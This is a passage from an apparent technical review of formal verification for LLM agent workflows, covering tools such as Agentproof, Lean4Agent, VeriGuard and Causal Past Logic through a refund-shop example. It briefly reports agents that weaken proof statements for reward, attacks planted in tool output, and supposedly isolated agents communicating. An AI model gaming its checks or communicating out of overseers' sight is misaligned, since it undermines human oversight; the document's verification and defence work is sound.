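Ramani and colleagues argue that formal verification is still worthwhile because an LLM's own verdict carries no guarantee. Formal verification also leaves a model and a formula that a person can inspect and check again. But the guarantee applies to the model that GPT-5 wrote, and the study compared verdicts with the correct labels without measuring whether those models matched the plans. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a bad translation can easily produce the right one. Ramani and colleagues did find cases in which a model passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was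 meant to do.

### How a sound checker gives false assurance

A model checker is sound if its reports of "no violation" are always true of the model and formula it received. Call the workflow model $M$ and the formula $\varphi$. A pass establishes

$$M \models \varphi,$$

meaning that every run of $M$ obeys $\varphi$. The shop, however, cares about the rule it had in mind, $\psi$. It can conclude that $M \models \psi$ if $\varphi$ implies $\psi$, so that every run allowed by $\varphi$ is also allowed by $\psi$. One approval per payment implies one approval per order, but the reverse is false. If the shop meant one per payment and the LLM wrote one per order, the checker will pass a workflow that can pay the same refund twice. The checker has made no mistake, and a more powerful one would give the same answer.

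A formula that is too strict is easier to notice than one that is too loose, because the checker returns a counterexample, or the monitor blocks a legitimate refund and somebody complains. A loose formula raises no alarms, so most of the mistakes that remain in a shop's rules are likely to be of this kind, and they let wrong payments through.

In the extreme case, a formula forbids nothing. Suppose the rule refers to an event called "refund_paid" but the payment agent records "payout". The event "refund_paid" then never occurs, so every run obeys the rule. Tolmach and Klaus describe the same fault in a mathematical translation. An LLM received the deliberately wrong step that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). The LLM declared $x$ to be a natural number in its translation. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so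 the false step became provable.

The shop can detect this fault by using the checker to search for a run in which a large payment happens. If no such run exists, the rule passed only because it never applied.

### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software projects to use formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October with the company Theorem, showed that they now take much less. Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project.

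The proofs cover 239 entry points into these libraries (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They show that the program exits normally for any input under 64 MB in a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

The project mostly avoided the translation problem. Its specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which are programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. According to OpenNET, an automatic procedure converted these tests into formal specifications, so nobody had to interpret an English sentence. "It must not crash" is also a rule that nearly every developer wants, and it needs little local knowledge. (OpenNET also mentions a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows RFC 1950, a written standard. That proof did need a formal version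 of a document in English, though a technical standard is far more precise than a refund policy.)

A payment made without a manager's approval resembles what Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls a logic bug, in which software conflicts with the implicit rules for how it should work. The payment doesn't crash anything, and logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Even if the shop proved that its payment software never crashes on any input, the software could still pay every refund twice.

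Making proofs easier to produce helps more with finding bugs than with ruling them out. Tolmach and Klaus cite a developer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and obtained 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. The quality of the formal model mattered less there because a developer can confirm a suspected bug in the real code. If the formal model had passed every check, the developer could not have confirmed the absence of bugs in the same way, and the result would have been only as reliable as the model and the specification.

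When verification takes little work, it is also tempting to let one LLM write the model, the specification and the proof. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove instead of finding the bug. They contrast this with seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its verification took years of expert work on the specification, which forced people to think about what they were proving.

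The change is probably small for the refund shop. A workflow with four agents has few possible paths, and a model checker could search them easily long before 2026. The shop's difficulty is deciding what the policy means. Easier proofs do make it practical to check a workflow against several readings of the policy at once. If the workflow satisfies the strictest reading, the shop doesn't need to settle which one was intended.

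### Catching a wrong rule

Clarification by a person has the best evidence among the remedies, since it raised nl2spec's accuracy from 44.4% to 86.1%. However, it is hard to know when to ask for it. In nl2spec, the LLM translates each sentence several times, and the tool shows the alternatives and the share of runs that agreed. The manager will see the ambiguity if some runs choose one approval per order and others choose one per payment. But if every run chooses one per order, the tool shows full agreement, even if the rule was meant to require one per payment. Semantic entropy also misses the error when a model repeats one wrong answer.

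Decomposition, in which the LLM translates a long requirement piece by piece, should help with a different kind of error, such as **G**(a ∧ b), where the parts are right but their combination is wrong. Dantas and colleagues conclude that it reduces errors of meaning without eliminating them, and they found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. Decomposition also can't recover information that the sentence lacks. For example, the refund policy has phrases for the amount and the manager, but none for how many payments an approval covers.

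Testing a rule on example traces would expose this omission. Given two candidate formulas, a program can search for a trace that obeys one and breaks the other. For the refund formulas, the shortest such trace is "approve, pay 150, pay 150". Without knowing any logic, the manager can then say whether the payment agent should be allowed to do this, and the answer rules out one of the formulas.

This search can find an error only if at least one candidate formula handles the case correctly. Both refund formulas wrongly allow two payments of 75 dollars, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. Asking a different LLM for a third formula might help, but the multiple-choice studies found that models often make the same errors.

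The shop can also run the formula on past orders that a person has labelled as acceptable or not. New kinds of task lack such records, as Dantas and colleagues point out, but an established shop has plenty. This test can miss errors that affect only rare cases. If a formula misjudges one order in 100, a random sample of 100 past orders will contain none of the misjudged ones about 37% of the time. The shop would do better to add rare cases by hand, such as a refund of exactly 100 dollars, a split refund, a repeated payment or an approval that arrives late. A person should also decide the right verdict for each, because LLMs can overlook errors. When they judged specifications for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, they missed a quarter of the faulty ones, according to Tolmach and Klaus.

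## Checking an agent workflow before it runs

Once the refund shop has a formula it trusts, it can check its workflow against the formula before any customer writes in. LLMs do most of the work in that workflow, and nobody can prove what an LLM will write. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the LLM may choose any step the surrounding program permits. If the program lets the policy researcher pass a case either to the reviewer or straight to the payment agent, the check assumes that the researcher may do either.

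The resulting proof is about the program around the models, so it still holds after changes that would make a test result out of date. The agents can't take a path that the program lacks, even if the shop replaces its LLM or a customer hides malicious instructions in an email. A similar tool, AgentVerify, uses the same idea. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes AgentVerify as treating the LLM as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside a finite-state machine, which is a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states.

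### From code to graph

Developers often build agent workflows with a framework, a library that handles the hand-offs. Agentproof reads code written for four frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. In LangGraph, the developer lists the steps and the transitions between them. In AutoGen, the order of steps can follow from a pattern such as taking turns, and in ADK it follows from how agents are nested inside one another. Agentproof turns workflows from all four frameworks into the same kind of graph, in which every node has a type, such as LLM, tool, human or router (a step that picks the next branch).

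General model checkers could check the same properties, but a developer would first have to describe the workflow again in the checker's language. For one email workflow with eight nodes, that description took about 60 lines.

Some checks need only the shape of the graph. Agentproof looks for exits that no path reaches, dead-end steps, and loops with no path to an exit. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so those emails stop there without an error message. Agentproof reports the exact path to the dead end. It also checks whether every branch out of a router has a condition, whether every tool node lists its tools and, if the developer asks, whether the graph includes a human node.

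### Finding the path that skips the reviewer

"No payment before approval" is a rule about order, so the shape of the graph isn't enough. Suppose the shop's code permits these transitions:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| Intake | research |
| Research | review or pay |
| Review | record approval or reply |
| Record approval | pay |
| Pay | reply |

A developer added the transition from research to pay so that obvious cases would go faster. The reviewer may refuse, so a visit to the reviewer doesn't count as an approval, and the workflow records the approval in a separate step.

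The rule becomes an automaton, a small machine that reads one event at a time and remembers only its current state. This one has three states:

| Current state | After an approval | After a payment | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | approved | violated | waiting |
| Approved | approved | approved | approved |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated |

A refused refund leaves the automaton in "waiting", which breaks no rule, so the automaton matches the weaker version of "until" that the shop needs. Once the automaton reaches "approved", it stays there, so it implements the looser reading of the policy, which requires only one approval per order.

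The checker now explores the graph and the automaton together. It keeps track of pairs, each consisting of a node and the automaton's state after that node's event. From a pair $(v, q)$ and a transition from $v$ to $u$, it reaches the pair

$$(u, \delta(q, e_u)),$$

where $e_u$ is the event at $u$ and $\delta$ looks up the new state in the table. The search starts at (intake, waiting) and moves to (research, waiting). From there it reaches (review, waiting) and (pay, violated), so it stops and reports the path "intake, research, pay".

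If the developer deletes the shortcut, the search reaches seven pairs. The automaton is still waiting at intake, research and review, and has reached "approved" at the recording and payment steps. The reply step appears in both states because customers get a reply after either a refusal or a payment. No pair contains "violated", so no run that follows the graph can reach the payment step before an approval. Six nodes and three states allow at most 18 pairs, so the search always finishes, even if loops in the graph allow infinitely many runs.

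Agentproof uses this construction, and its "until" automaton has the same three states. But the published grammar for its rules doesn't allow "not" in the first half of an "until" rule, so the shop couldn't write "(not pay) until approve" directly. Xavier and colleagues report that all 15 of their test policies can be expressed in the rule language, but they wrote both the policies and the language, a bias they acknowledge.

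Such rules are easy to get wrong. One of the paper's sample policies requires that a deployment is eventually followed by an approval, so it accepts an approval that arrives after the deployment. The automaton that the paper defines for rules of this form treats only a second deployment without an approval in between as a violation, so a single unapproved deployment would pass.

If the approver is a person, the shop can instead use Agentproof's coverage check, which deletes all the human nodes from the graph and tests whether the payment tool is still reachable. If it is, some path avoids every human. The shop has to request this check by name, because the basic human check tests only whether the graph contains a human node. The Agentproof package page gives an example where a human reviews fetched data before a tool stores it. If a developer added a path around that human, the graph would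 still pass the basic check as the paper defines it.

### Eighteen workflows

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. It found structural defects in 5 of them, including a group of brainstorming agents that take turns forever. Another check found that 10 of the 18 broke a policy requiring human approval.

These percentages don't estimate how common such faults are, because Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included faults. The 27% mainly shows that the tool found those faults. The 55% comes from the basic check, which counts only workflows with no human at all and would miss one in which a path avoids the human. They also applied the policy to every workflow, including low-risk ones that, they concede, may not need anyone's approval.

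In a more informative comparison, Xavier and colleagues simulated runs by generating ten random paths through each workflow and checked them against the 15 policies. The exhaustive search found every violation of the "forbidden tool" and "must be followed by" rules that appeared in these paths. It also found one that did not appear in them, a missing human review after an agent drafts an email. One extra violation is little evidence, but testing tends to miss faults like this one, which occur on paths that few runs take.

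The structural checks are fast, taking 0.04 milliseconds for a graph with 50 nodes, 4 milliseconds for 1,000 nodes and 105 milliseconds for 5,000 nodes. Xavier and colleagues didn't time the search for violations of order on graphs that large, but it explored at most 24 pairs in any of the 18 workflows.

Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to the claim that static checks find structural defects in under a second, because it rests on this one study. The algorithms are standard, as Xavier and colleagues say, but the extracted graph may not match the program. In their tests, the extractors found every node and transition in 27 small examples, but real code is more varied. In LangGraph, the extractor recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would mistake a step called "manager_approval" for an LLM step and raise a false alarm. A step called "humanize_reply",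 in which an LLM makes the wording friendlier, might count as a human step and hide a real gap.

Assuming that the model may do anything also causes false alarms, because Agentproof ignores the conditions on transitions. Suppose the program sends refunds over 100 dollars to a manager and pays smaller ones directly. The coverage check fails because the graph contains a path to the payment tool that avoids the manager, even though ordinary code guarantees that no large refund takes that path. Xavier and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. The shop could avoid the false alarm by splitting the payment tool into one that rejects anything over 100 dollars and one for larger payments, and requiring human review only before the second.

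### Proofs that assume the model does its job

Following the right steps is of little use if one of them lacks the information it needs. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof language Lean to check for such gaps. (This is not the team behind Conformal Social Choice.) The paper covers workflows in which a single agent works through several steps, not teams of agents.

Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which should hold when it ends. In the shop, the reviewer might need the text of the return rule and the amount of the refund. According to their postconditions, the researcher should supply the text of the rule, and the intake step should supply only the order number. No earlier step supplies the amount, so the proof fails at the reviewer. Agentproof would report no error, because the path from intake to reviewer exists.

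The proof depends on an assumption that Wang and colleagues call LLMExec. It states that if a step's preconditions hold, the LLM can carry out the step so that its postconditions hold. For a simple chain, Lean then has to check for every step $i$ that

$$Q_0 \land Q_1 \land \dots \land Q_{i-1} \Rightarrow P_i,$$

where $P_i$ stands for the preconditions of step $i$, $Q_1$ to $Q_{i-1}$ for the postconditions of the earlier steps, and $Q_0$ for what the workflow receives at the start. (The full system also handles branches, loops and steps that can't see earlier messages.)

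So Agentproof allows for the model's worst behavior, while Lean4Agent assumes that the model succeeds at every step. If the researcher quotes the 14-day rule when the 30-day rule applies, the Lean proof still holds. Adding "the correct rule" to the researcher's postconditions wouldn't help, because LLMExec would then assume that the researcher finds it.

An LLM also writes the conditions, using the English instructions for each step. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 conditions by hand and found errors in 36 (2.5%). This rate is much lower than in the translation studies in the previous section, perhaps because each condition describes one short step. All 36 were too loose, an error that triggers no warning. Correcting them didn't change which of the 12 workflows passed.

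### Why an 11.94% advantage is not a guarantee

To find out whether the check predicts success, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 candidate workflows. For each of two tasks they picked three workflows that passed the Lean check and three that failed, at random, and ran them with five LLMs, including GPT-5.2:

| Task | Solved by workflows that passed | Solved by workflows that failed | Difference |
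|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software problems | 58.3% | 43.5% | 14.8 points |
| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% | 27.5% | 9.1 points |

The paper's headline figure of 11.94% is the average of the two differences, so it is in percentage points. All the workflows had already passed an ordinary format check, so the Lean check must have detected something else that matters.

But workflows that passed the check still failed on more than 40% of the software problems, and workflows that failed it solved more than 40% of them. The proof shows that the conditions fit together, but it assumes that the LLM carries out each step correctly. Whether the agent solves the problem depends on how well the LLM does this. The shop also can't use an average over many problems to predict what will happen to one refund.

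The comparison is also small, with three workflows in each group, so one unusually good or bad workflow could shift the result considerably. Part of the check enforces rules of good design. Of the 40 workflows for reading papers, 21 failed, but only 8 still failed when Wang and colleagues removed the rules that apply to a workflow as a whole. One such rule forbids an agent's verdict on one answer option from influencing its verdict on the next. Workflows that follow sensible rules like this may well do better on multiple-choice questions, with or without a proof.

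Repairing a workflow gives better evidence that the faults matter, because it compares two versions of the same workflow and the change addresses the fault that the check found. In one failing software workflow, the instructions referred to earlier findings that the steps had no access to. Wang and colleagues changed the type of the steps to give them access, and the workflow then passed the check. GPT-5.2 solved 62% of the problems with the repaired version, up from 52%, and GLM-5 solved 60%, up from 48%. A similar repair to a paper-reading workflow raised GLM-5's score from 22% to 43%. These results cover only two workflows.

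On the software task, an LLM judge was a poor substitute for the formal check. GPT-5.5 gave an average score of 3.3 to the workflows that passed the Lean check and 5.7 to those that failed, even though the ones that passed worked better. On the paper-reading task, it mostly agreed with the Lean check. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a simpler program checking the same conditions would have done as well as Lean.

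Lean4Agent can also examine a trace after a run to find the step where LLMExec failed. An LLM judges the conditions that are too vague for a program to decide, such as whether the agent has enough evidence that a bug fix is complete. These made up 158 of the 1,460 conditions. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which reuses the library to reward agents during training, also uses an LLM judge for such conditions.

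### A proved policy that checks each action

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, prove something smaller. They leave the workflow alone and verify a short program that decides whether to allow an action. The user states a policy in English, and an LLM writes a Python function for it along with formal constraints on what the function may do. The system can ask the user about ambiguities, and it tests the function on examples. Then Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove

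$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\},$$

which means that if the preconditions hold when the function $p$ starts, the postconditions hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the error message goes back to the LLM, which revises the function or the constraints.

For the refund shop, the function could take the refund amount and whether a manager has approved it. The postcondition would be that whenever the function returns "allow", the amount is at most 100 dollars or a manager has approved. Nagini can prove this for every possible amount, while tests check only the amounts chosen for them.

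While the agents run, VeriGuard calls the function before each action. Another LLM extracts the function's two inputs from the agent's messages and context. If a message reads "the manager should be fine with this" and the LLM records it as an approval, the function works as proved but still allows a payment that nobody approved. The shop could avoid this by reading the approval from its order database. Miculicich and colleagues chose an LLM because the data may be unstructured and fixed code would be less flexible.

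They tested VeriGuard on single agents under attack, for instance from malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Across four types of attack, an undefended agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for 51.9% of them, and with VeriGuard for none. However, a simpler defence, which gave an LLM the same information and asked it whether the action complied with the policy, also stopped every attack. VeriGuard's advantage was that the agents completed more of their tasks:

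| Model | Tasks completed with an LLM judge | Tasks completed with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 85.1% |

How the system responded to a violation had a large effect on task completion. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 38.1% of its tasks when the system blocked the whole action. It completed 63.3%, the figure in the table, when the system stopped only the offending tool call and prompted the agent for a new plan.

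The proof contributed little to VeriGuard's measured security. When Miculicich and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time, the share of successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. The proof may still matter for inputs outside the benchmark, which is the reason for having one, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

A proved policy can still give wrong answers. In a second test, on rules about what certain users may do on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o made the right decision in 95.1% of cases, and about 9% of the actions it blocked were permitted. Since Nagini checks the function only against its constraints, such mistakes can come from constraints that misstate the rule or from inputs that the LLM misread. Miculicich and colleagues say a user has to check the constraints by hand for the verification to be sound.

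### What lies outside the proof

The largest omission is the content of the messages, so the shop still needs uncertainty estimates or a person to catch an approval made under the wrong rule.

A graph also leaves out plans that agents make while they run. Some frameworks let a program add agents or change transitions during a run, and a proof about the old graph doesn't cover the new one. Checking a graph the size of the shop's workflow takes well under a millisecond, so the program could repeat the check after every change. Rechecking doesn't help when the design allows almost any transition. In a peer-to-peer team, every agent can message the payment agent directly, so the workflow breaks the shop's rule at the first check.

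It is unclear how many real systems have a fixed graph. Dantas and colleagues say that realistic deployments mostly generate their plans during the run. But *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of the 20 deployed systems in its case studies followed a workflow that developers had set in advance. In its survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. Twenty cases is a small sample, and developers may have given agents more freedom since then, but the study is direct evidence that graph checks suited many of the systems in use in 2025. A refund process with a fixed sequence of approvals would be well suited to these checks.

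Finally, a proof covers only the channels in the model. If the graph has no transition between two agents, the check assumes that neither can influence the other, even though they may share a folder or a database. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI had communicated with each other.

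The shop can depend less on its graph by putting the rule into the payment tool. If the tool looks up a recorded approval before it sends any money, an unapproved request fails no matter which agent sent it or how it arrived. The proof then covers one short program, but it still relies on the rest of the system to ensure that only the reviewer can write approvals into the record and that two simultaneous requests can't both use the same approval.

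## Verifying agents that run at the same time

Suppose an order has a refundable balance of 100 dollars, and the customer has written twice, once about a broken lamp and once about a late parcel. To answer faster, the shop lets two refund agents, A and B, work in parallel. Each reads the balance, takes half a minute to decide, approves a refund of 60 dollars and writes the new balance. If both read the balance before either writes, both see 100 dollars and approve the refund, and each writes a new balance of 40 dollars, with the second write overwriting the first.

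Each agent reads before it writes, which leaves six possible orders, or interleavings:

| Order of events | Total refunded | Balance recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 60 | 40 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 60 | 40 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 120 | 40 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 120 | 40 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 120 | 40 |
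| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 120 | 40 |

In the first two orders, the later agent finds only 40 dollars and refuses. The recorded balance is the same in all six orders, so checking it at the end of the day would not reveal the error. A graph check would also pass, because each agent follows a permitted path.

The order of entries in an approval log shows when each event happened, but not which agents knew about it. For example, the log could contain "A approves 60, B approves 60" whether or not B had seen A's refund.

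### What an agent could have known

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) defines rules in terms of the information that could have reached an agent. An event is causally visible to an agent if it is one of the agent's own earlier events or if a chain of messages leads from it to the agent.

In his example, a test agent and a security agent examine a change to a program, and a committer agent decides whether to merge it. The tests pass and the committer receives the result. A later test fails, but the committer decides before that message arrives. A monitor that read one log sorted by sending time would find the failure listed before the decision and block the merge, even though the committer had received only the passing result.

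Causal Past Logic (CPL) is a language for guards, the conditions an agent evaluates when it chooses a branch. It looks backwards in time, so the agent never has to wait for future events to evaluate a guard:

- **Y** φ means that φ held at the agent's previous event.
- φ **S** ψ ("since") means that ψ held at some point and φ has held at every later event of that agent.
- @A(φ) means that φ holds at the latest event of agent A that is visible here.
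- @A.x is the value of the variable x at that event.

Adapted to the refund shop, the payment agent's guard could be

$$@\text{Reviewer}.\textit{refund} = \textit{refund}\ \land\ @\text{Reviewer}\big((\textit{status} \ne \text{withdrawn} \land \textit{status} \ne \text{pending})\ \mathbf{S}\ \textit{status} = \text{approved}\big).$$

The equation requires the reviewer's latest visible event to concern the refund the payment agent is about to pay. The rest requires an approval that the reviewer has not visibly withdrawn. The reviewer sets its status to "pending" whenever it starts a case, so an approval from an earlier case does not count.

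To evaluate such guards, every agent keeps a vector clock, which is a list of how many events of each agent are visible to it. It also stores the truth values of the guard's parts at each agent's latest visible event. Each message carries a copy of this information. The recipient takes over an entry only if the sender's count is higher, so an old message that arrives late cannot overwrite newer information. "Since" needs no stored history because

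$$\varphi\ \mathbf{S}\ \psi \;\equiv\; \psi \lor \big(\varphi \land \mathbf{Y}(\varphi\ \mathbf{S}\ \psi)\big).$$

Bollig proved that the monitor always computes the correct truth value for the event at which the agent evaluates the guard, and checked the proof in Lean. The proof covers the algorithm but not the Python code that runs it, and it does not show that the reviewer was right to set its status to "approved".

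The practical evidence is preliminary, and no experiment measured whether these guards prevent bad merges in real projects. The merge guard took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding transmission time, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In another test, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32 agents. GPT-6 Astra wrote correct workflows in all six attempts at two small tasks. In one attempt, it first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history, but its own tests exposed the mistake.

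A correctly evaluated guard can still permit a mistake. In Bollig's example, the committer merges a change that has already failed a test. To prevent this, the committer has to ask the test agent for its current state and wait for the reply. CPL also would not have prevented the double refund, because neither agent could see the other's refund, so the guard "no other refund is visible" would have been true for both.

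### One workflow, many local programs

CPL extends ZipperGen, a Python framework presented in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026). ZipperGen is designed to rule out deadlocks, in which agents wait for messages that will never come. Suppose the intake agent decides whether a case needs a manager to approve the refund. The payment agent must then find out whether to expect the manager's message, or it may wait forever.

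In ZipperGen, the developer writes one global workflow that specifies every message and which agent owns each decision. The framework derives a local program for each agent, a step called projection. It also adds control messages to send each decision to the agents that take part in either branch.

Bollig and colleagues proved in Lean that every partial run of the derived programs can continue to a complete one. The proof assumes that loops end and that calls to LLMs and tools return, and it covers only coordination. When GPT-4.1 wrote ten workflows for a small arithmetic problem during a run, all ten passed ZipperGen's checks at the first attempt and ran to the end, but four returned the wrong number because they misapplied an instruction about division by zero.

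The shop could prevent the double refund in ZipperGen by giving one agent sole control of the balance. Both refund agents would send it their requests, and it would handle them one at a time. If both agents used tools that write to the same outside database, the deadlock proof would still hold, but the double refund could happen.

### Shared memory and slow decisions

Many agent frameworks let several agents write to the same memory. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Sajjad Khan models each operation as a read, a generation phase in which the LLM works for seconds or minutes, and a write. Databases have long had similar problems, but their transactions are usually much shorter, and a database can undo a failed one. Nobody can unsend an email. Khan formalises four failures in this model:

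| Failure | What happens | Example in the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | Another agent changes a value between an agent's read and its write | The double refund |
| Phantom tool | A tool disappears after an agent has planned to use it | An agent calls a refund tool that the shop has just removed |
| Causal cascade | A result stands although someone has retracted the result it relied on | A refund stands after the reviewer has cancelled the approval |
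| Tool-effect reordering | An agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it issued | The confirmation email goes out before the payment |

Stale generation has an exact definition. Operation $i$ of one agent reads a value at time $r_i$ and writes at time $w_i$, and another agent's operation $j$ changes that value at time $w_j$. The generation is stale if

$$r_i < w_j < w_i$$

and the value that $i$ read differs from the one that $j$ wrote. If A writes first in the double refund, B's operation is stale because B read 100 before A wrote 40 and then wrote its own result.

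Khan used two formal tools for different purposes. He described the failures in TLA+, and its model checker found an example of each in systems with at most two agents, two memory cells and four operations. The same failures can occur in any larger system, because the additional agents can stay idle. But if the checker doesn't find a failure in a small system, that failure may still occur in a larger one.

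He used Verus to prove properties of programs written in Rust. All his detectors except the cascade detector report a failure exactly when the recorded trace contains one. The cascade detector also raises false alarms, for instance about starting values that no agent wrote, because a plain log does not record retractions.

He also wrote programs that manage the shared memory and proved that they prevent stale generation. Separate, smaller programs prevent the other three failures, and only the one that prevents cascades has processed sessions from real LLMs. All the proofs rely on a few stated assumptions, chiefly that Rust's locks work as intended.

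A detected failure does not always affect an agent's decision. Khan gave agents the up-to-date value and compared their new decisions with the old ones. Agents that reviewed a document changed their verdict in all 43 cases, and agents that resolved support tickets changed theirs in 18 of 33. Agents that wrote their own text did not change their decision in any of 100 cases.

### Where the failures occur

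Khan ran his detector on 600 of the traces published with MAST, the catalogue of multi-agent failures, and found no stale generation. He could convert only about half of the published traces, and few of those involved agents that read and then overwrote shared memory. The risk depends mostly on the system's design. In workflows modelled on public templates, stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of 500 sessions without one.

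Existing frameworks also lose data through a simpler fault, the lost update, in which one agent's write overwrites another's. On Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, Khan had four agents add steps to a shared plan at the same time, and 18 of 24 additions disappeared without an error message. He does not count these losses as stale generation, because Letta gives each agent the current plan every time its LLM generates text.

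He also found reordering in LangGraph, which runs all the tool calls from one LLM turn in parallel. GPT-4o mini had to set up a database in five steps, from creating it to sending it live traffic. It issued all five calls together in 18 turns, and they took effect out of order every time. When the last step was the fastest, live traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. The conversation history still listed the results in the intended order, so a developer who read it would have found nothing wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued one call at a time and never had the problem. Running the calls one after another removed the fault for every model. The delays were simulated, so the experiment does not show how often the fault occurs in practice.

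### What prevention costs

The shop has two standard ways to prevent the double refund. With locking, agent A reserves the balance before reading it, and B cannot start until A has finished. With validation, both agents work freely, but the system accepts a write only if the values the agent read have not changed since. B's write would fail, and B would start again with a balance of 40 dollars. The shop must not send the money until the write has succeeded, or validation comes too late to stop the second refund.

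Validation adds few tokens when conflicts are rare. In 155 pairs of sessions with GPT-4o mini, with up to 16 agents competing for the same data, the percentage increase in token use was about 1.08 times the percentage of writes that the system rejected. Each rejection therefore requires roughly one extra generation, and if the system rejects 14% of the writes, the agents use about 15% more tokens.

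Khan's headline figure of 8% for validation is less informative because it comes from a test in which a program triggered retries with a fixed 5% probability.

In one of three workloads, where three agents handled support tickets in sequence, locking raised the cost per session by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It added almost nothing to the cost of the other two. In one of those, an editor and a reviewer shared a document, and both locking and validation discarded the reviewer's write in every session, so anyone who needed the review would have to pay to run it again.

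The validation used in this comparison was also weaker than the version with the unconditional proof. It did not check read-only operations, and 3% of the ticket sessions still contained a stale generation.

### Why many agents are harder to verify than one

Most research on verifying LLM agents does not address agents that run at the same time. Dantas and colleagues compared the safety topics that seven tools cover and found that only Agentproof addressed multi-agent systems, and only in part.

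A checker for a single agent has to explore that agent's states. If each of $k$ agents has $m$ states, the group can have up to $m^k$ joint states. Four agents with 10 states each can have up to 10,000, and ten agents can have up to 10 billion. The number of interleavings, the possible orders of the agents' steps, grows even faster. Two agents with two steps each have 6 interleavings, while four agents with five steps each have more than 11 billion.

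Khan encountered this growth in a model of a system whose agents write code in parallel. With two agents and three operations, the model checker explored all 9.3 million states in 38 seconds. With three agents and six operations, it had found more than 150 million states after ten minutes and still had not finished.

Better software can help in many cases but probably not in all. Checking an LTL rule against a group of interacting agents is PSPACE-complete in the size of the agents' separate descriptions. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A method that was fast in every case would prove that P equals PSPACE, which most complexity theorists think is false. *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking* (2010) proves a version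 of this result that holds even if the checker can process part of the input in advance.

This applies to the worst case, and the shop can still check four agents with a few steps each. To keep such checks feasible, a designer should limit what the agents share and run them in parallel only where the time saved matters.

Some questions are harder still because they concern what agents could achieve by cooperating, such as whether the intake agent and the researcher could together get a refund paid whatever the reviewer does. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express these questions. Their difficulty depends on the agents' information and the kind of strategy they may use, according to the review *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023).

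Agents have imperfect information if they see only part of the system, and perfect recall if they can base a decision on everything they have seen so far. LLM agents with separate conversation histories roughly fit this description. ATL model checking is undecidable for agents with both features, so no algorithm can answer every such question correctly. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves this by building agents that simulate an arbitrary computer program. A general method for checking ATL properties of such agents could therefore determine whether any given program runs forever, which is known to be impossible.

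LLMs have a limited context, so they don't have perfect recall, but a checker still could not go through every possible conversation history. The shop can often use a simpler check, which looks for runs of the workflow model that include an unapproved refund. If there are none, no group of agents can cooperate to cause one within that model. This check may reject a design that is safe only because the agents lack the information to exploit a gap.

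The shop could also restrict what each agent sees. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) showed that the problem becomes decidable when the agents' observations form a hierarchy, with each agent seeing at least as much as the next. This would allow an orchestrator that reads everything its reviewer reads, but not two specialists who each see documents hidden from the other. Even with a hierarchy, the check may be slow.

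### Checking the parts separately

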